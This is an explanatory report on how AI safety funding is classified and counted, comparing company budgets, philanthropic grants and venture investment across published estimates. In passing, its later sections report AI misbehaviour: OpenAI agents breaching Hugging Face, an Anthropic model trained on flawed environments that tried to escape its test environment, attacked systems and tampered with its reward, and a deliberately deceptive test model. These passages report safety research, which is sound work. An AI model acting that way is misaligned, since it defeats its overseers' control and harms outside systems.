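# How funding for AI safety work is classified: AI companies, independent organisations and strategic investments

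## Who pays for AI safety work, and what has to be classified

AI safety work is research, testing and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The harms range from a chatbot that helps a user make a weapon to a future system that its makers can no longer control. Companies that build AI do some of this work, and nonprofits, universities and government institutes do the rest. Philanthropists, governments, investors and the companies' customers pay for it. Estimates of the total funding differ widely, largely because people disagree about which activities and organisations to count.

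AI safety research grew out of worries about machines far more capable than people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about such machines as a threat to human survival, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that recast the worry as five technical problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. Later branches of research include alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and control (methods for limiting the damage a misbehaving model could do).

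### Safety, alignment and capabilities

Researchers do not agree on a definition of AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed at a conference in April 2025, covers technical work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and excludes policy research. It notes that others define the field differently and does not claim that its own definition is better. Funders often use a broader definition and also pay for policy and governance teams.

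A simple example of AI safety work is a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons before they reach a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). The filter makes only one kind of harm less likely, and it doesn't change the model, which may be just as likely as before to answer those questions if they get through.

Alignment research is the part of AI safety work concerned with steering advanced AI systems "to reliably act as we intend them to", as the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put it in a February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is a typical example. It describes adding artificially generated text to the large body of writing from which a language model first learns, so that the model is better aligned before later training shapes its behaviour.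 The method worked and had only a marginal effect on the model's general abilities.

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more capable, whatever its effect on safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for verifying that AI companies have slowed down, Dean and Larsen (2026) give as central examples experiments to improve algorithms and data, and the training of more capable models. Reasoning training is a familiar example, in which developers teach a language model to work through a problem in steps and spend longer on it before answering.

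According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI researchers succeed when they demonstrate that a system can do something, while alignment researchers need evidence that nobody can push a system into doing a particular thing. The 0.1% of test cases that a system fails are therefore more informative to alignment researchers than the 99.9% that it passes.

The contrast helps less with mixed-purpose work, which advances both safety and capabilities. The standard example is post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from its first body of text. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the AI research institute Epoch AI, post-training techniques can improve a model's reasoning or stop it from answering malicious requests. The same engineers and computers may serve both purposes, and a company has no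 commercial need to record the costs separately.

Some conceptions of alignment remove the distinction between safety work and product development. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a view on which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. On that view, better task performance is better alignment, so a good deal of ordinary product development would count as alignment research. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) draws on the engineering of safety-critical systems to argue that alignment should not count as part of safety at all, since a system can meet its designers' intent and still hurt people. An estimate of safety spending based on the task-performance view could credit AI companies with billions of dollars a year, while one based on the engineering view would exclude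 even philanthropic grants for alignment research.

Anyone measuring safety work therefore needs a rule for mixed-purpose work, which can be counted as safety, counted as capabilities, or split between them. Dean and Larsen count it as capabilities if it has any positive effect on capabilities, though they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss real capabilities work, and they point out that the simplest robust rule would be to count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. Both pairs want to check whether companies are slowing down, and a strict rule suits that purpose because companies being checked have an incentive to relabel their work. It is less suited to measuring how much safety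 research exists, because it gives a low figure by design. Anthropic used a milder version, counting work that served both aims equally as capabilities, when it put safety's share of its research computing at about 6% for a sample week in July 2026, as reported by Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

### Performer, payer and instrument

Once a piece of work counts as safety work, it still has to be classified by who does it, who pays for it and what form the funding takes. The work may be done by a frontier AI company (one that builds the most advanced models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind), a nonprofit, a university or a government institute.

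A philanthropic grant is money given for a purpose, with no ownership or financial return. A company budget is money a firm has earned or raised and allots to its own staff and computers. An equity investment buys part-ownership of a company and may rise in value. Some investors make strategic investments, which also bring them influence, access or a commercial relationship. A $10 million grant is gone once the recipient has spent it, but a $10 million shareholding may be worth $50 million a few years later, or nothing. The company may also have spent the cash on data centres, so a total that adds grants and shareholdings together is hard to interpret.

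The answers to the three questions can also suggest different classifications for the same money. The UK government's AI Security Institute announced a research fund called the Alignment Project in 2025. Its backers include government bodies in Britain and Australia, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and several companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026 it had over £27 million and had made its first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million). According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy administers that grant and the AI Security Institute runs the selection, so the money passes through two other organisations before it reaches, say, a university cryptographer.

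The $7.5 million would count as company money in a tally by who pays, and as money for outside researchers in a tally by who does the work. OpenAI calls the research independent and says its funding does not influence which projects are selected. That claim is OpenAI's own, but it is credible because the institute uses a selection process that predates the donation. Independence here means freedom from a company's control through money, governance, staff ties or access to its models, and a researcher can be independent in only some of these respects.

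### A nonprofit and a company

FAR.AI, which started in 2022 and runs a coworking space in Berkeley, California, is a dedicated safety organisation, meaning that its main purpose is AI safety work and it does not sell frontier models. Its research covers topics such as how attackers can make AI systems fail and how models deceive. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it announced more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 and named five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving (the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund (supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body). FAR.AI planned to use the money to expand its research team from 15 people to more than 30, start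 a technical governance team, support at least 20 fellows a year and add a third annual workshop.

The list of five makes the funding look more evenly spread than it was. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* records an April 2025 grant of $6.65 million over two years, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, for events and outreach. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces the record of a second Good Ventures grant, made in September 2025, of $28.675 million over three years for the research team, fellowships and governance work. The two grants total $35.3 million, so Good Ventures supplied most, and perhaps nearly all, of the funding FAR.AI announced. Spread over the years they cover, the grants come to about $13 million a year.

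FAR.AI also funds AI safety work. The *Grantmaking* page of its website describes a programme for academics and independent researchers that runs on a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy. For example, Nicholas Tomlin of the University of California, Berkeley, received support for work on explaining the decisions of AI systems that play chess and Go better than any person. Adding Open Philanthropy's grants to FAR.AI's would count the regranted money twice.

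FAR.AI has also changed how it describes itself. In January 2026 it called itself an independent nonprofit research organisation. Its website now calls it "an AI security research and adoption non-profit" and also advertises pre-deployment testing and consulting with frontier model developers. Neither this work nor the grant from an industry-backed fund gives a company control over FAR.AI, but anyone applying a strict enough test of independence would have to decide whether each counts against it.

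Anthropic, by contrast, sells Claude, a family of AI models that businesses use to write software and handle office work. Former OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2021 because they were concerned that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about 14 times the figure for the same months of 2025, with nearly 12,000 organisations each spending at least $100,000 a year. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, and the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

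Investors, with Amazon and Google among the largest, have supplied even more money than customers. Anthropic raised $141.1 billion between its founding and the end of September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Its stock market listing in November and the accompanying private share sales brought in more than $107 billion.

Some of this money pays for safety research, but outsiders cannot tell how much from the accounts. Epoch AI divides company spending into R&D compute (computing power for research and training), other compute, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety. For Anthropic, it cannot even separate out staff costs.

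Anthropic is so much larger than FAR.AI that a small change in how its spending is classified affects the total for AI safety more than a large change for FAR.AI. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. One per cent of that is about $90 million, nearly three times the $30 million that FAR.AI announced for the whole of 2025. Counting even a small share of Anthropic's spending as safety work makes nonprofits a very small part of the total, while counting none of it leaves a much smaller field funded largely by grants.

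### Why the label matters

Advocates of more spending commonly call AI safety neglected, meaning that it receives little money relative to its importance. The Singapore Consensus, for example, calls for faster investment in safety research so that it can keep pace with commercially driven growth in AI capabilities. Published totals differ in what they include, so how neglected the field looks depends on which total one accepts. If company research counts, the shortage may lie mainly in work that companies have little reason to do, such as investigating one another or advising regulators.

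Donors face the same question. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, groups charities for potential donors, and AI safety organisations feature prominently. Mowshowitz had served three times as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and found in 2025 that many good applicants were outgrowing the fund's ability to support them. Donors could reasonably disagree about whether another $10,000 is useful, depending on whether they look at that shortage or at Anthropic's budget.

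The source of safety funding can matter to donors as much as the amount. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If OpenAI had been paying Redwood's salaries, readers would have had reason to discount the findings. Several funders can also lose money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how exposed safety funding is to a crash in the value of AI companies. A tally that records only the recipients would not show this risk.

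The safety label brings companies credit or blame. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) publicly assesses them. It praises Anthropic's comparatively detailed safety framework, for instance, and criticises the industry's frameworks in general for having "weak teeth". *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* starts from an informal ranking of companies by the resources they devote to making AI go well. Its author's acquaintances generally accept this ranking, which places Anthropic ahead of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Where such a reputation helps with recruitment, regulators or customers, a company has a motive for safety-washing, which means presenting ordinary product or capabilities work as safety work to gain credit.

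Views on what counts as AI safety funding fall broadly into three groups. Some people would count the safety research that frontier AI companies do, because they think the work matters more than the employer. OpenAI made part of this case when it announced its grant to the Alignment Project, arguing that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and very large amounts of computing. Others would count only independent work, since a company chooses which questions its staff study and which answers it publishes. A third group would ignore the employer and count money by its counterfactual effect, meaning what changes compared with what would have happened without it. On this view, money spent on research that a company needed for its product anyway counts for little, while a grant that lets FAR.AI hire someone who would otherwise have left the field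 counts in full.

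## How published estimates count safety spending

Published totals for AI safety spending run from $1.75 million for 2014 to almost $2 billion for 2026. Most of that rise is real, but the estimators followed different rules. Early estimates included the cost of safety researchers employed by companies, but the most detailed current tally leaves it out, even though the companies have since grown enormously. Estimators have also disagreed about when to count a multi-year grant and how to count money that one funder gives through another.

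### The 2017 estimate

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) is an early and unusually open attempt to total spending on AI safety. Seb Farquhar wrote it for the centre, a charity that promotes effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He added up the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that machines far more intelligent than people cause human extinction or an equally permanent disaster.

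Farquhar counted a project if its own staff, or other people in the field, thought of it as AI safety. The total includes ethics research, public outreach and training in rational thinking for people in the community. It leaves out policy work on the AI of the time and computer scientists who worked on verification (proving that software does what it should) for other reasons. Where an organisation did only some safety work, Farquhar estimated the share from its list of projects.

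Farquhar counted company research in the same way as other safety work, asking some of the researchers, and others outside the companies, how much of their time went on safety. The estimate assumed that a full-time researcher cost about $300,000 a year, including overheads and compute. Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, which would cost $0.9 million to $1.2 million for a full year. OpenAI and Google Brain, another of Google's research groups, had about one between them or one each. The largest group was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million.

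Farquhar saw a problem with estimating staff costs this way, because several key researchers had recently left nonprofits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI. A researcher who made that move could add about ten times as much to the tally as before while doing much the same work, so part of the growth in spending came from higher pay.

Two of Farquhar's accounting rules are stricter than those in most later tallies. Farquhar tried to count money in the year the work took place. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, awarded a round of research grants in 2015, but Farquhar assigned 37% of that money to 2016, 31% to 2017 and the rest to later years. Farquhar also counted money that passed through several hands only once, where the work happened. For instance, one research centre at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was funded by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy through the Future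 of Life Institute, and it appears only as an Oxford project.

The totals were $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017 that Farquhar called a very loose guess.

### The 2023 overview and its company figure

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) begins with earlier totals. The careers advice charity 80,000 Hours had estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. McAleese gives Farquhar's figure for 2017 as about $9 million, which is the number now commonly cited but is lower than Farquhar's own forecast. Part of the gap may be the $1 million that Farquhar provisionally included for a rationality-training charity whose accounts were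 not yet public.

McAleese counted research aimed at risks from advanced AI, such as existential risk, and left out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. The figures come mainly from the funders' public grant databases, and McAleese updated them in January 2025. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in 2023 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn, about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, granted $6.67 million, and McAleese judged about two-thirds of it to be for AI safety. The three total roughly $80 million.

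About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy. To avoid double counting, McAleese subtracted those gifts from Open Philanthropy's total and counted them only in the smaller fund's. McAleese counted multi-year grants in full in the year they were awarded. An $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research centre, therefore falls entirely in 2021, although it covered five years. Farquhar's method would have spread it out, adding about $2 million a year. Counting grants in full in the award year is why Open Philanthropy's annual figures vary so much in McAleese's chart.

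The chart of total funding contains no company research at all. McAleese estimated that separately, by asking what it would cost to fund the companies' safety teams if they were nonprofits like MIRI or Redwood Research. The calculation multiplies the size of each team by a typical salary and then by a factor for everything else an employer pays for. To find the factor, McAleese took the tax returns of the two nonprofits and divided total expenses by wages. The answer was 1.6 for MIRI and 3.3 for Redwood, and McAleese settled on "about twice" as a rule of thumb. The inputs and results were these:

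| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Yearly contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture (a London start-up) | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

McAleese ran these ranges through Guesstimate, an online tool for calculating with uncertain quantities, and got $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The arithmetic is easy to check by hand. The middle of each team range times the cost per person gives $5 million for DeepMind, $7.5 million for OpenAI, $15 million for Anthropic and $3 million for Conjecture, or $30.5 million in all. (Anthropic's cost per person is a little low by McAleese's own rule, since twice $360,000 is $720,000.)

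The result depends heavily on the factor of two. The same teams would have cost about $26 million with MIRI's ratio and about $53 million with Redwood's. The result depends even more on the team sizes, which are guesses. For each of the three large companies, the high guess is four times the low one. McAleese also thought the total was probably too low, because a company like OpenAI spends far more on compute than any nonprofit does. The $32 million is best read as the cost of replacing the researchers. It isn't an estimate of what the companies spent, so quoting it as company safety spending is a mistake.

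The estimate also depends on who counts as a member of a safety team. As evidence that $32 million was plausible, McAleese listed companies' contributions to safety, beginning with OpenAI's invention of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This is a form of post-training, and so a clear case of mixed-purpose work. The calculation has no step for splitting such work between safety and capabilities, so whoever estimates the size of the safety team makes that split implicitly.

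Adding the company estimate to the three funds gives a total of about $110 million for 2023, with a little under 30% coming from companies. McAleese did not publish this combined total, and listed the remaining sources separately: about $1 million a year from universities outside the main funders' grants, at least $1 million from individual donors, and two $10 million funds that the companies had announced for outside researchers. These sources can also overlap. For example, the US National Science Foundation's $20 million safety programme included $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

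### A 2025 figure for American safety organisations

A widely repeated figure from 2025 counts spending by the organisations that receive safety funding. According to Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), which introduces an annual survey of the AI industry, the 11 major safety organisations in the United States would spend a total of $133 million that year, less than the frontier AI companies spend in a day.

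The comparison sets the spending of outside safety organisations against $133 million a day spent by AI companies. That is about $49 billion a year, so it must be the companies' total spending, including chips and data centres. The total also includes whatever the companies spent on their own safety research, none of which is counted on the safety side. The comparison does show how small the outside organisations are next to the companies that several of them study.

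The estimate is compatible with the grant figures for the same year, even though Coefficient Giving alone gave about three times as much. It covers only 11 American organisations, which leaves out groups in other countries, individual researchers and many training programmes. Grants are also awarded before the money is spent, as with FAR.AI's two multi-year awards from 2025.

### The 2026 funder bulletin

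The most complete current list of grantmakers is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where people post proposals publicly and donors choose which to fund. Manifund published the bulletin in July 2026 and revises it regularly. The 1 November version lists 13 funders, with the amount each gave in 2025 and the amount Manifund expects each to give in 2026.

Manifund lists $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025. This is the sum of the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, $324.3 million from one devoted to advanced AI and $85 million from one that covers global catastrophic risks. Both figures are uncertain. In September 2026 Coefficient said it had committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2025. That is more than the AI fund's whole public list, so some grants must be missing from it. The $85 million may include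 work on other catastrophes, and the total for that fund was $97 million a few weeks earlier, before Coefficient apparently re-dated or reclassified some grants. A reasonable estimate is anywhere from about $350 million to $410 million.

The row for 2026 is $1 billion. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post that encourages people to apply for jobs at Coefficient, gives the same figure: about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, plus more from dozens of other donors whom Coefficient advises. The $1 billion was a plan, and at the start of November Coefficient's two public lists showed $287 million for 2026. The lists omitted some large awards, including a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, which was larger than the entire $110 million for 2023.

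The other rows are smaller, and the evidence behind them varies a good deal:

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000 million | Its stated plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Manifund's guess from partial announcements |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | A target in hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | Its upper limit for all its causes |
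| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | A target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Results of its main grant round |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | Manifund's guess |
| BlueDot Impact | $11 million | Ten months of grants, scaled up to a year |
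| GTR AI Safety Fund | $10 million | A pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $8 million | Ten months of grants, scaled up to a year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million | Mostly money left over from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| **Sum** | **$1,852 million** | |
| **Sum without the OpenAI Foundation** | **$1,602 million** | |

Manifund gives no total, but its 2026 figures add up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the $566 million in the 2025 column. Coefficient accounts for 54% of the 2026 sum. The comparison slightly overstates growth, because the 2025 column is blank for Astralis, which was already making grants before 2026.

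Without the OpenAI Foundation, the total is about $1.6 billion and Coefficient's share rises to 62%. There are good reasons to consider this figure as well. The foundation gave nothing for AI safety in 2025. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. The $250 million counted for it is nearly twice that sum, the only one it has announced. AI resilience is a broad heading that includes defences against biological and cyber attacks and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation's wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, which matters if the aim is to count only money from outside the AI companies.

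Several other rows could be wrong by large amounts. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* based its estimate for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, on a counter on Longview's website. The counter showed Longview's total for reducing AI risk rising from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and doubling the increase gave about $350 million for the year. By November Manifund had replaced this with the $200 million from the hiring materials. But if the counter was right and the increase didn't include older grants, Longview had moved $177 million by the middle of the year, and $200 million looks low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to give between $20 million and $40 million across all its 2026 rounds, but recommended $63 million in its main round alone. Macroscopic's $100 million also has to cover animal welfare and support for democracy,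 so its row is probably too high.

### Money that appears twice

Manifund warns that some money appears in more than one row, but says this shouldn't change the overall picture much. Its notes contain enough detail to check this for 2026.

Moskovitz's giving is the largest possible overlap. He and Tuna are Coefficient's main funders, and in 2026 he also became a donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he is paying for $29 million of the main round and Tallinn is paying for $34 million. Moskovitz also pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which a panel of evaluators advises several donors at once. The table counts his combined total of about $34 million twice if it comes out of the $1 billion that Good Ventures is giving through Coefficient, but not if he is giving it separately.

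Smaller sums are also counted more than once. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 and put about $2 million of its last money into Lightcone Commons, so that money is probably in both the last row of the table and the Lightcone row. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pool of several donors' money for urgent projects, made $2.8 million of its grants through Manifund's platform in the first ten months of 2026, nearly 40% of the $7.05 million that Manifund reports for the same period. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has begun to make grants, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 to spend over three years, and a further grant in September 2026 to take over one of Coefficient's programmes.

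At worst, about $50 million is counted twice. This assumes the largest possible overlap in each case, including that every dollar BlueDot gives away in 2026 is also in Coefficient's figure for the year. Removing the repeated money lowers the total from $1.85 billion to $1.80 billion, or from $1.60 billion to $1.55 billion without the OpenAI Foundation. Manifund's judgement holds up for the overlaps it can identify, and the uncertainty in Longview's row alone is about three times the double-counted amount.

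The overlaps that outsiders can't see may be larger. Longview mostly recommends grants that donors then make themselves. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and does not name all of them. If a Longview client put $10 million into Astralis's fund on Longview's advice, both organisations could accurately report having moved the money, and the table would count it as $20 million. The more of the field's money passes through advisers and pooled funds, the less reliable it is to add up a list of funders without knowing the original donors. Farquhar avoids this problem by counting money where the work happens, but that requires collecting the budgets of hundreds of organisations.

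Adding the columns for different years also counts some money twice. Coefficient granted BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot's 2026 awards to individuals come partly from that grant. The sum of the two columns, about $2.4 billion, would include both.

Manifund has since tried to track individual grants. *Announcing Trace* introduced a public database in August 2026, which held $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants. By November the total had reached $3.5 billion. That increase of $0.7 billion in under three months is more than the field would give in that time at the bulletin's rate, so much of it must be older grants that Manifund had only just found. Both totals cover all years, so they aren't comparable with an annual figure.

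Trace is more useful for looking up a particular grant than for its total. Manifund cautions that AI sorted most of the grants by cause and may have made mistakes, and that the figures for funders that don't report are its own best guesses. These guesses can be rough. Trace lists the Tactical Opportunities Fund as giving $25 million in 2026, while the bulletin, from the same organisation, expects $40 million.

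### Why the bulletin has no line for company budgets

Manifund left the companies' internal safety research out of its bulletin, but didn't argue that it isn't real safety work. It compiled the list for people who want funding, want to donate or want to work in grantmaking, and an internal research budget is of no use to them. Outside researchers can't apply for money from the salary budget of DeepMind's safety team, for example, and donors can't add to it. McAleese also wrote for people looking for funding, but wanted a global picture too, and so had a reason to estimate the companies' contribution.

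Money that companies offer to outsiders is harder to classify. Manifund describes some of it in a list of funders that it left out of its table. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. At $50 million a year, that would be the seventh-largest row in the table. Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, has promised $5 million. The list also includes a joint programme of two US government agencies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation. Britain's AI Security Institute has no row either. Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which do have rows, contribute to its Alignment Project, so adding the project to the table as it stands would count their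 contributions twice.

The $1.85 billion is a good estimate of philanthropic grants. Presenting it as the world's spending on AI safety is misleading, because that leaves out companies and governments without giving a reason. Including companies could easily change the order of the table, because even 1% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending for the first half of 2026 is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute from its main round.

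### What venture-capital trackers mean by the phrase

Investors use "AI safety funding" to mean the money that start-ups raise by selling shares when their products are meant to make AI systems safer to use. *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) uses the term this way. Its publisher, New Market Pitch, sells market research and uses the article to advertise a longer report, so the company has an interest in describing a lively market, but the article's counting rules are clear. It includes publicly disclosed share sales of at least $300,000 by companies whose core activity is measuring, reducing or governing the harms and failures of AI systems.

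Under those rules, investors put $369 million into such companies in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first five months of 2026, for a total of $1.43 billion across 54 deals. Three deals make up more than 80% of the 2026 money. LMArena, which compares AI models with one another, and Goodfire, which works on interpretability, each raised $150 million, and WitnessAI, which monitors how AI systems behave in use, raised $58 million.

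The $626 million for 2025 and the $566 million in Manifund's column for the same year cover almost entirely different funding, although the totals are similar. None of the investors that New Market Pitch names, among them Lightspeed Venture Partners and Andreessen Horowitz, has a row in the bulletin. The investors' money buys shares, while Manifund's column consists of grants. Start-ups can spend the investment on salespeople and offices as well as research, and much of what they build is for businesses that want to check whether their chatbots follow company policy. Farquhar would have left out most of this spending, since the people doing the work rarely describe their purpose as preventing extinction.

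Interpretability is a branch of safety research whether a charity or a venture-capital firm pays for it, so a tally organised by kind of work would have to include at least part of Goodfire's spending. Counting the whole $150 million in the year Goodfire raised it would distort the tally more than counting a multi-year grant in a single year does, because nobody outside the company knows how long the money will last or how much of it will go on research.

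## The case for counting safety research done inside AI companies

Anyone who counts Goodfire's interpretability research needs a reason to leave out the same kind of research at Anthropic. People who would count both classify research by the problem it addresses and the harm it might prevent, regardless of who employs the researcher. Farquhar's 2017 estimate followed this rule.

In *Career update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini describes choosing a job at Anthropic over starting a nonprofit or moving to a university. One reason was that leaving a company after two months would not harm anyone else, whereas abandoning a new nonprofit that early would waste donors' money. Carlini also expected Anthropic to allow work on the safety concerns that had motivated the job search. A tally by employer would count Carlini's salary at the nonprofit but not at Anthropic, even if the research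 were identical.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours makes a version of this argument in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024), which draws partly on surveys of people the charity regards as experts. It lists company jobs that aim directly at catastrophic risks, such as alignment research, writing safety policies and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It says a person can reduce risk in these jobs "even if the company you're working for overall is making things more dangerous". So counting the work doesn't require approving of the company. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns engineers against joining the companies, yet credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark alignment research.

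In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic sorted research by content into capabilities research and two kinds of alignment research. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" tests whether those methods work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback counts as alignment capabilities research. Anthropic acknowledged a long-running debate over whether this method, which also makes money, was safety research, and argued that it was, partly because later safety methods built on it. The stricter rule Anthropic used for its 2026 computing figure might exclude such work, so classifying research by content doesn't settle how to classify mixed-purpose work.

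### Access to unreleased models and to training

Some safety research is hard to do without a frontier model, and Anthropic gave four reasons for this in 2023. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a person to judge. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If a future model is dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from a model of that size.

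Anthropic added that safety researchers need more than ordinary customer access, which lets them send a model questions and read its answers. Interpretability research requires seeing a model's internal workings, and studying how training goes wrong requires the ability to train it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Vox in 2023 that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models". In one such experiment, Kaplan's colleague Evan Hubinger built a version of Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to see whether standard training would remove the deception. The Vox reporter noted that the argument could look self-serving, since it also justifies raising billions of dollars.

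In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models were too weak to deceive or act on their own in any serious way. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. If he is right, access to frontier models was less valuable when Anthropic first argued for it in 2023 than it is now, which somewhat weakens that argument.

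One experiment shows what access to a company's own training environments now makes possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company collected 80 of its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards for success. Models had cheated in these environments during real training, or reviewers had found that they could. Researchers deliberately trained a model in the same class as Claude Opus, one of the company's larger models, on all 80, then tested it in simulated scenarios modelled partly on the Hugging Face breach. The model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had already released, didn't misbehave to the same degree.

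Outsiders could have built their own flawed environments and probably found something similar, but they couldn't have learned whether the flaws in a real company's training process produce this behaviour, because only the company had its training environments.

For much other research, though, outsiders get frontier models early enough. Automating part of safety research, for instance, first requires building a lot of software around the model, which can take longer than the months between a model's first use inside a company and its release. Outsiders can also do interpretability research and further training on models whose developers publish the weights. Redwood Research, which is not a frontier company, developed much of the early work on control. On this view, the main shortage outside the companies is computing, which grantmakers, governments and cloud providers could pay for.

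Anthropic gives some outside organisations unreleased models to test for dangerous abilities. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how fast its development was speeding up, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic has said that six METR staff will get "employee-like" access.

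However, the companies decide how much of this access to grant. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in but finds that the access falls short of what they promised, because the companies also have intellectual property to hide. Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models in the summer of 2026, after Claude models had broken into real computer systems during testing. It had good reasons and briefly paused its own tests too, but no outside tester could have overruled the decision.

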